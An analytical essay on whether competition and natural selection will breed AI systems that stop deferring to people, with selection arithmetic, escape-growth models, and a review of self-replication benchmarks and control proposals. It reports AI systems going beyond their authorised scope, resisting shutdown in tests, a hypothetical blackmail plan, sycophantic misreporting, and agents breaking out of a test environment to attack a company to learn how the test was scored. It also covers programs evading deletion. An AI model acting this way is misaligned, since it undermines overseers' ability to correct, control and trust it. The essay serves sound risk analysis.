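Lewontin's conditions for natural selection don't specify who or what decides which variants reproduce. Dogs met these conditions while people were killing aggressive dogs or keeping them from breeding, and most dogs became friendlier as a result. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks switches between two senses of natural selection. He uses the minimal sense, which requires only Lewontin's conditions, to show that AI systems undergo natural selection, but his evidence that it produces selfishness comes from blind selection, in which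 nobody chooses which variants reproduce.

Biologists commonly treat a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems domesticated by this criterion, at least up to the time they wrote. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to develop and release it, not because GPT-4 competed and reproduced in the wild. Some systems improve themselves or use evolutionary search to solve problems, but people decide whether to launch, change or abandon them.

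Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. An army could select them for killing people efficiently, and they would count as domesticated as long as the army controlled their reproduction. Domestication can also leave some wild instincts in place. In a popular version of the paper, Boudry notes that cattle still kick and struggle when distressed, even after thousands of years of breeding, and he proposes that AI systems should not have even a hint of an instinct for self-preservation. This might be easier for an AI developer to achieve than for a cattle breeder, because the developer doesn't start with an animal that already has the instinct from natural selection.

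Hendrycks had anticipated the objection in an appendix. He argues that developers choose what keeps them competitive, which is often not what they would prefer, so the distinction between artificial and natural selection is of little use. On this view, nearly all commercial AI development proceeds by natural selection.

Boudry and Friederich are right that Lewontin's conditions can't show that AI systems will become selfish, because the outcome depends on what people select for. Hendrycks is also right that people may select under competitive pressure, and that their choices can add up to something none of them wanted. But this pressure produces less deferential systems only if those systems compete better, which he would have to show separately.

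Darwin described a case between natural selection and deliberate breeding that fits the market for AI agents better than either. In what he called unconscious selection, people keep the animals they value most without planning to change the breed. Similarly, a company that buys whichever agent does the most work may unintentionally help breed agents that ignore limits, if such agents get more done.

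### Whether users select for submission

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) sides with Boudry and Friederich. He argues that living things have values because they must constantly rebuild their own bodies, and natural selection has eliminated those that did this badly. A thirsty animal looks for water, but an AI system does nothing to restore its electricity if the supply fails. It exists to produce answers for people, who also give it its goals.

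Heylighen thinks technologies spread because they are useful. He thinks this makes AI systems submissive, so that they flatter and agree with their users, instead of selfish or dominant. He warns that chatbots confirm unhealthy beliefs, which has already led to cases of psychosis and suicide.

This is a good reason to doubt that selection for usefulness would directly build a drive to survive. But a system without such a drive can still refuse to defer, as the shutdown tests described earlier suggest. Heylighen gives the example of an AI system that tries to save its user's job by looking for information it could use to blackmail the user's boss. He expects developers to prevent such obvious abuses by training systems to respect ethical limits.

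Sycophancy is also a poor substitute for deference. A system that tells its user what they want to hear may say it followed an instruction when it didn't. Hendrycks predicts sycophancy too, but he classes it with the harmful traits that could help a system spread, because appearing useful can win customers as effectively as being useful.

### What buyers reward

Buyers usually want an agent that obeys them, which is different from wanting one that lets its developer correct it or respects limits that protect other people. A landlord who uses an agent to fill his flats will be annoyed if it ignores his instructions about rent, but he may not mind if it misleads the tenants.

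Even an agent that obeys its buyer takes up somebody's time when it asks permission. Suppose each question takes three minutes to answer, and an agent that guesses is wrong one time in fifty. The buyer saves time by letting it guess unless the average mistake wastes more than 150 minutes. Buyers will therefore pay for deference where mistakes are serious and they bear the consequences themselves, but they have reason to prefer an agent that doesn't ask where mistakes are minor or mainly harm somebody else.

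Boudry and Friederich point to aviation as an industry where competition has improved safety. Airlines want passengers to see them as safe, so they investigate accidents thoroughly. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. But passengers have an unusually strong reason to care about safety, because a crash could kill them.

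Nuclear power, their other example, became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, although early critics had expected competition to erode its safety. Buyers probably had less influence in this case, because a household can't tell which reactor its electricity came from. Apart from the technology's intrinsic safety, the popular version of the paper attributes the improvement mainly to public fear of radiation. It also describes today's rules as excessive, so public pressure can push safety beyond what some experts think worthwhile.

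Hendrycks also admires aviation regulation, and reports that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent in twenty years. But he notes that regulators wrote many of the aviation rules after fatal accidents. He wants AI rules to be written before an accident happens, which makes sense if one could be too large to recover from.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate than reactors or aircraft, partly because general-purpose AI can fail in far more ways than a reactor, whose engineers can concentrate on known dangers such as loss of coolant. But they argue that developers and regulators will also test general-purpose AI in more ways, so many criteria will shape it.

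The other difficulty is that engineers don't fully understand how AI systems work. Boudry and Friederich answer that breeders selected successfully for centuries without knowing about DNA, although they sometimes got unpleasant surprises, such as poisonous potatoes. They see no reason why either difficulty would favour selfishness. This is fair, but both difficulties make it harder to find and remove systems that have become less deferential for some other reason.

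The popular version argues that even hostile governments would not want AI systems that pursue their own aims and might turn on their makers. Hendrycks's example of an arms race shows why governments might accept such systems anyway. If leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their weapons by giving them more autonomy, but would certainly lose a war otherwise, they may take the risk rather than wait for the obedient weapons they would prefer.

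### A commercial advantage against a developer's checks

In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, that Hendrycks had reached extreme conclusions without a formal model, although such models are common in evolutionary biology and economics. He asked for a model that included two simple ideas: that people, at least in the early days, will spread the AI systems that please them, and that people can use contracts to give AI systems incentives.

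The arithmetic of breeding can represent the first idea. Suppose a company offers many versions of an agent, and each week it installs more copies of the versions that customers like best. Some versions are less deferential and don't ask permission when they should. They win a fraction a more new installations than the others, and the developer's checks find and withdraw a share e of them each week. The ratio of less deferential to deferential versions then changes each week by a factor of

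(1 + a)(1 − e).

If a is 0.05 and e is 0.02, the factor is 1.029. Less deferential versions that start as one installation in a hundred will make up half after about 161 weeks, just over three years. Their share grows because they win customers slightly faster than the developer removes them each week.

If the checks catch 10 per cent a week instead, the factor is 0.945. If the less deferential versions start as half of all installations, they fall to one in a hundred after about 81 weeks. The checks have to catch about 4.8 per cent a week to stop these versions from spreading.

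These checks must continue after release. If nobody checks again, a test that catches 90 per cent of the less deferential versions before launch delays their spread by only about 47 weeks.

Every developer also has to check for less deferential versions and remove them. Suppose one developer has 60 per cent of installations and catches 10 per cent of these versions a week, while a rival has the rest and catches none. The less deferential versions gain 5 per cent a week in the rival's products, and they keep spreading there whatever the stricter developer does. This happens even though the average catch rate across both developers starts at 6 per cent, which seems high enough to stop them. The example supports Hendrycks's claim that safe systems from some developers don't remove the risk from others.

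If Cowen's first idea is right, less deferential agents might be at a disadvantage. He doesn't want ruthless employees or research assistants, and doubts that everyone else does. If customers prefer agents that ask before acting, the less deferential versions will decline even without checks. This is plausible for buyers who pay for their agents' mistakes.

Accidents could also turn a company's competitive advantage into a disadvantage, but they would have to be frequent or very damaging. A company that gains 5 per cent on its rivals each quarter doubles its size relative to theirs in about three and a half years. If it lost half its customers in each accident, it would need to have an accident about that often to lose everything it had gained.

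OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, discussed earlier, is relevant to both quantities. The model was better at finishing difficult tasks but went beyond its authorised scope, which suggests that a less deferential model can have a commercial advantage. OpenAI held it back anyway, so checks can outweigh that advantage. We can't tell from one decision how often developers would do the same, and neither Hendrycks nor Boudry and Friederich estimate a or e.

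Cowen's second idea comes from principal-agent theory, which studies how one party can get another to act on its behalf without watching everything it does. If an agent doesn't mind risk, a contract that makes it bear the full consequences of its choices can, in theory, produce the best possible result. An agent that dislikes risk will do less work than is ideal but may still do a fair amount. People might stop investing in an agent that did no work.

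Such contracts are hard to use with AI systems because the agent has to want the payment and be able to bear a loss, and an AI system usually has no money that a court could take. Like the exchanges between species described earlier, a contract would also be better at getting useful work from an AI system than at getting it to accept being shut down.

### Measures that could change the outcome

Hendrycks proposes combining several safeguards because he expects each to have weaknesses. Some apply to individual systems. Developers could add an artificial conscience, a separate part of the system that blocks unacceptable actions even when nobody is watching. They could also use other neural networks to inspect a system for deception, which would raise e if it worked.

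Developers could also check whether a system reports its beliefs honestly. Hendrycks warns that selection could then favour systems that deceive themselves. A system that sincerely believed a dangerous plan was safe would pass the check. As an example of self-deception in people, he cites a survey in which 94 per cent of academics said they were in the top half of their field.

He suggests a simulated parliament to keep a system from pursuing one moral theory to an extreme. If people put a 40 per cent chance on utilitarianism, 30 on Kant's ethics and 30 on virtue ethics, each theory would get a matching share of the delegates, and the system would act on what the delegates negotiated. This might make the system's decisions more moderate, but the system would not defer to people unless the parliament also had to accept being overruled by them.

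Hendrycks suggests that, with people's help, many AI systems could band together to restrain any that sought too much power, as groups of people have done with would-be tyrants. He calls this an AI Leviathan. It would fail if one system became stronger than all the rest combined, and could be catastrophic if the systems colluded against people.

Developers might also make AI systems' spread depend on human wellbeing. Hendrycks compares this with corals, which shelter algae and receive up to 90 per cent of the organic material the algae produce. But corals give the algae something they need, while developers would have to impose the dependence on AI systems artificially. He expects selection to eventually favour systems that escape this dependence, because they would be more efficient.

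Regulation and international agreements could reduce the competition. If every developer had to make its agents ask permission in the same situations, no company would lose customers to a rival by complying, and *a* would fall close to zero wherever regulators could enforce the rule. Boudry and Friederich also expect regulation to help keep selfish systems from gaining an advantage, so the two sides agree more about what to do than about what will happen without intervention.

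Hendrycks also advises against giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's influence over which systems spread. For example, if systems had a right not to be switched off, a developer could no longer withdraw the less deferential ones she found, and e would fall to zero however good her checks were.

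## What happens when reproduction is no longer under human control

A developer who is not allowed to switch off a system still decides what to build next. The argument from natural selection applies in full only when the creatures breed or copy themselves without permission, so that nobody makes that decision.

### How fast deference fades

While a breeder favours deferential animals, the ratio of deferential to ordinary animals is multiplied each generation by (1 − c)(1 + s), where c is the fraction of offspring an animal loses by deferring and s is the advantage it gains from the breeder's selection. When she stops selecting, s falls to zero, but deferential animals still have fewer offspring. The ratio is then multiplied by 1 − c each generation, however strict the earlier breeding was.

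Suppose deferring reduces a creature's reproduction by 2 per cent (c = 0.02), while the breeder's selection raises the reproduction of deferential creatures by 50 per cent (s = 0.5). The breeder needs about 30 generations to raise the deferential share from one in a thousand to 99 per cent. If she then stops controlling reproduction, the share takes about 227 generations to fall to half, or about 137 if one copy in a thousand also loses the trait through a copying error. Bred deference can therefore last long after the breeding ends if it reduces reproduction only slightly. Without copying errors, the share falls to half after about 44 generations when c is 0.1, and after seven when c is 0.5.

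The reproductive disadvantage of deference probably changes after an escape. An animal that never meets people again receives no orders, so a disposition to obey them barely affects its reproduction, and only copying errors and drift erode it. The disadvantage becomes large if the former owners come looking for their animals. Suppose they call, and each generation they catch a fifth of the deferential animals before they breed, but none of the others. Then c is 0.2, and half the population ignores the call after about 21 generations.

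### How a small uncontrolled line grows

An escape can matter even if it involves very few individuals. Suppose an uncontrolled line starts at one-millionth of the size of the controlled population and grows 10 per cent faster each generation. It catches up after about 145 generations, since 1.1 to the power 145 is about a million. For the first 96 generations it stays below one per cent of the controlled population's size, so it is easy to overlook. About 48 generations after catching up, it outnumbers the controlled population by a hundred to one.

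The starting size matters much less than the growth rate. A line that starts a thousand times smaller needs only about 72 more generations. The time also depends on how long a generation lasts. 145 generations take 290 years for dogs that breed at two years old, and six days for programs that copy themselves every hour.

An escaped line of animals may not grow. An animal that leaves its owner no longer has any disadvantages from deferring, but it loses the food, shelter and protection the owner provided. If it loses more than it gains, its line shrinks and dies out. Biologists who followed feral dogs in the mountains of central Italy in the 1980s found that nearly all the pups died in their first year. The group kept up its numbers by taking in strays from nearby villages.

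### What feral animals lose and keep

Biologists call escaped domestic animals feral once they breed without human control. According to Human Progress, house cats are only partly domesticated by this standard. Wolves are wild because people never controlled their ancestors' breeding. A reader who commented on Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* thinks the difference between feral and wild animals matters for AI too. Feral dogs start with genes that people selected, so the reader claims, without giving figures, that they still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them.

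Tameness can be lost without genetic change. Kittens that nobody handles in their first two months or so usually remain afraid of people, so the offspring of a lost pet cat can behave like wild animals after one generation. The calculation using c therefore applies only to the inherited part of tameness.

Inherited changes take longer but can still be quick. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior compared the skulls of wild, farmed and feral American mink. Farmed mink had smaller brains for their size than wild ones. Feral mink in Europe, which descend from farm escapees, had recovered almost all of the difference within about 50 generations. Earlier studies of other feral mammals had found little such recovery. Brain size is also a poor guide to whether an animal would obey.

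Dingoes have lived mostly outside human control for far longer. They descend from dogs that people brought to Australia more than 3,000 years ago, or perhaps a thousand generations ago. Over a thousand generations, a c of 0.02 would reduce the ratio of deferential to ordinary animals by a factor of about 600 million. Yet Angie Johnston and her colleagues found in 2017 that captive dingoes made eye contact with people more than wolves did, though less than dogs.

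This suggests that dingoes have kept some of their ancestors' interest in people, but an animal can look at people without obeying them. The comparison has other weaknesses. Aboriginal people often raised dingo pups, most of which returned to the bush as adults, so contact with people never ended. The dogs that reached Australia may also have lacked some traits that breeders later gave to dogs elsewhere, in which case dingoes did not lose those traits.

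In the American West, people still catch feral horses, whose ancestors escaped or were released generations ago, and train many of them to carry riders. Evidently an animal can keep the capacity to learn obedience without showing any while it lives free. Nobody seems to have measured obedience in the same lineage before and after an escape, so the value of c is unknown even for dogs.

### Evolvable AI

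Unlike a kitten, an exact copy of an AI model needs no upbringing, because it has the same weights as the original and so the same trained deference, wherever it runs. Deference could decline only if copies began to vary and the less deferential ones copied themselves more.

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that AI systems may soon be able to evolve like this. Their paper, *Evolvable AI*, uses that term for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. The abstract, which The Living Library reprints, describes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

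*Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, an article in The Brighter Side of News, reports that three researchers expect selfish behaviour by default when multiplication, heredity, variation and selection combine in an ecosystem. AI systems already have means of heredity, such as adapters (small sets of extra weights that developers can attach to a model) and merges (combinations of several models into one). The conditions do not include human-level intelligence. The rabies virus, for example, is far simpler than any mammal, but it changes mammals' behaviour in ways that help it spread.

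The breeder scenario is already common. AutoML-Zero bred short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered some central ideas of machine learning. A newer project, the Darwin Gödel Machine, keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model write altered versions of them and tests the results. The paper treats such systems as steps towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, because the designers chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring.

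The main evidence about the ecosystem scenario comes from artificial worlds. In Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago, programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* reports that the first programs to spread were shorter ones that copied themselves faster. Parasites then appeared, which needed other programs to reproduce, followed by programs that resisted the parasites and others that exploited them. Cooperation also evolved, and The Brighter Side of News adds that cheats then invaded the cooperators.

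Ray programmed none of these strategies, so Tierra is good evidence that selection alone can produce exploitation in software. It is weaker evidence about deference, because its programs were never disposed to obey people. A closer test would start with programs that halt on command, let them copy themselves freely, and count how many still obey the command after a few hundred generations.

The paper also expects AI to evolve faster than animals do. A dog can't genetically pass on what it has learned, but an AI system could write an improvement into the next version. It could also search public code for an ability it lacked, much as bacteria pick up genes for drug resistance from unrelated bacteria. Natural selection would then act on better variants than random errors usually produce.

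### Intelligence and controllability

Boudry and Friederich compared today's AI systems to domesticated animals. The three researchers consider this falsely reassuring, because farmers breed for traits such as milk yield or fruit size, which don't affect the farmer's control. But developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and people have been able to control animals largely by being cleverer than them. A caption from the paper, included in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, describes this as selection on a trait linked to controllability.

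Boudry replies that programmers have improved chess computers for decades, and that these computers now beat every human player but are no harder to control than before. He argues that a wish to dominate or survive has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess computers show that ability in one field can grow without any such wish. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that writes code and rents computers could use the same skills to escape its operator. Boudry's figure of thousands of generations is also for building a new drive, whereas losing deference can take only a few dozen. A lineage that had only stopped deferring might be less dangerous than one that fought for survival, but its former operators still couldn't get it to shut down by asking.

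### Control that is almost complete

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that the three researchers want people to keep "absolute and complete" central control of AI reproduction. They argue that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

Suppose an uncontrolled line of a million programs would grow by 10 per cent a generation if left alone. If the authorities find and delete a fifth of it each generation, it shrinks by 12 per cent a generation instead. But suppose a hundred of the programs can't be found and pass this trait on. The line falls to about 10,000 after 43 generations, and the campaign appears to be succeeding. After 97 generations there are a million programs again, and the authorities can find almost none of them.

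Imperfect control can still work, as it did against smallpox, which died out although vaccinators never reached everyone. But people have to notice an escape and act while it is small. At the same rates, a line of a thousand makes about 9,000 more copies before it dies out. If one copy in a million by accident becomes impossible to find, the chance of producing such a copy is just under one per cent. A line of a million makes about nine million more copies, so it would probably produce several.

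Some systems may also be beyond central control. Anyone can download, run and alter a model with openly published weights, and its developer can't recall the copies. The paper argues that such an ecosystem looks more like ecology than husbandry, in part because users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Boudry replies that this still isn't blind selection, since thousands of farmers and dog owners also bred domestic animals without a central plan, choosing different traits according to their tastes.

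Having many breeders is not the same as having none. But a criminal might breed a program to evade deletion and then release it. Once it copies itself, every attempt to delete it selects for copies that evade deletion, even though the criminal no longer chooses which ones reproduce.

### Whether AI is about to go feral

Boudry disagrees with the paper mainly about timing. He agrees that blind Darwinian evolution of AI would be dangerous, and he thinks some systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose. But he sees no sign that current techniques are bringing this close, and he doubts that it would be the end of the world. An edited version of his essay appeared in Quillette in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and the journal later published a shorter commentary.

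He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and security software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and docile AI systems could hunt the feral ones. He thinks the threat would be existential only if a rogue system improved itself too fast for anyone to respond.

The comparison with computer viruses is limited because people write most new viruses, and even those that alter their own code do so in ways their programmers planned. The record therefore shows that defenders can keep up with human programmers, but not whether they could keep up with natural selection. Parasites are also restrained partly by needing living hosts, but a fungus that infects many species of amphibian has helped to wipe out dozens of them, because it can persist in one species while another disappears. Feral AI systems would need electricity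 and computers, and would need people only for as long as people supplied these.

Boudry's other defence depends on AI systems that stay docile and are capable enough to catch the feral ones. This is plausible if developers still control most of the computers when the search begins, but catching the feral systems becomes harder as they multiply.

In their July 2026 *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued that even breeding could go wrong, because people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. They also appealed to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

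Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers the first point by again citing breeders who knew nothing about genetics. He also objects that precaution can do harm, as when countries suspended a COVID vaccine over blood clots even though the disease caused far more of them. This objection is weaker against a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, which Boudry himself endorses and which would sacrifice few of AI's benefits.

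### How close current systems are

To reproduce, an AI system that escaped human control would have to obtain money and computing power, copy its weights, start new copies and keep them running. The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench tests these abilities separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models in the April 2025 tests. It had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and on nine of the 20 when given only the hardest versions. The models could start copies on rented computers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

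In December 2025 the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025. It cautioned that an attempt would be unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, and it had not seen a model try to replicate spontaneously. Developers have released much more capable models since then, so current systems would probably score higher on these tests.

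*Evolvable AI* described known agents as incapable of full self-replication and noted that AI systems still depend on people for maintenance, according to The Brighter Side of News. By July, Müller and colleagues were writing that AI systems had already replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and had copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. For the first claim they cite a 2025 paper by Pan and colleagues, who found that 11 of the 32 systems they tested could make a working copy of themselves. These claims are compatible with those in *Evolvable AI*, because making a copy is much easier than paying for its electricity or replacing a computer that somebody has switched off.

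A reader of Boudry's second essay objected that the boundary between domesticated and feral had already collapsed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. This was a serious failure of control, and the agents cooperated without authorisation, but it was not natural selection, because that requires reproduction.

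No AI population is known to have sustained itself and evolved outside human control. Müller and colleagues say that the self-replication seen so far did not result from evolution, although they think it could lead to the ecosystem scenario. The populations in Tierra did evolve, but on computers that people ran. Computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine, have persisted for years against the wishes of the machines' owners without evolving new abilities. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) doubts that current trends in AI yet amount to a major evolutionary transition.

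Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a way to notice the change as it happens. They would check each deployed system for five properties:

- It can start new copies of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
- It can change them.
- Something, such as revenue or escaping detection, favours some versions over others.
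- It has access to outside resources such as cloud computers.

Developers of powerful agents would also have to record each version's ancestry, and could not release any version that obtained cloud computing or deployed itself without supervision. The checks could show that a system was close to becoming an independent lineage while somebody could still stop it. However, they would depend on developers keeping the records, and there would be no such records for a lineage that had already escaped.
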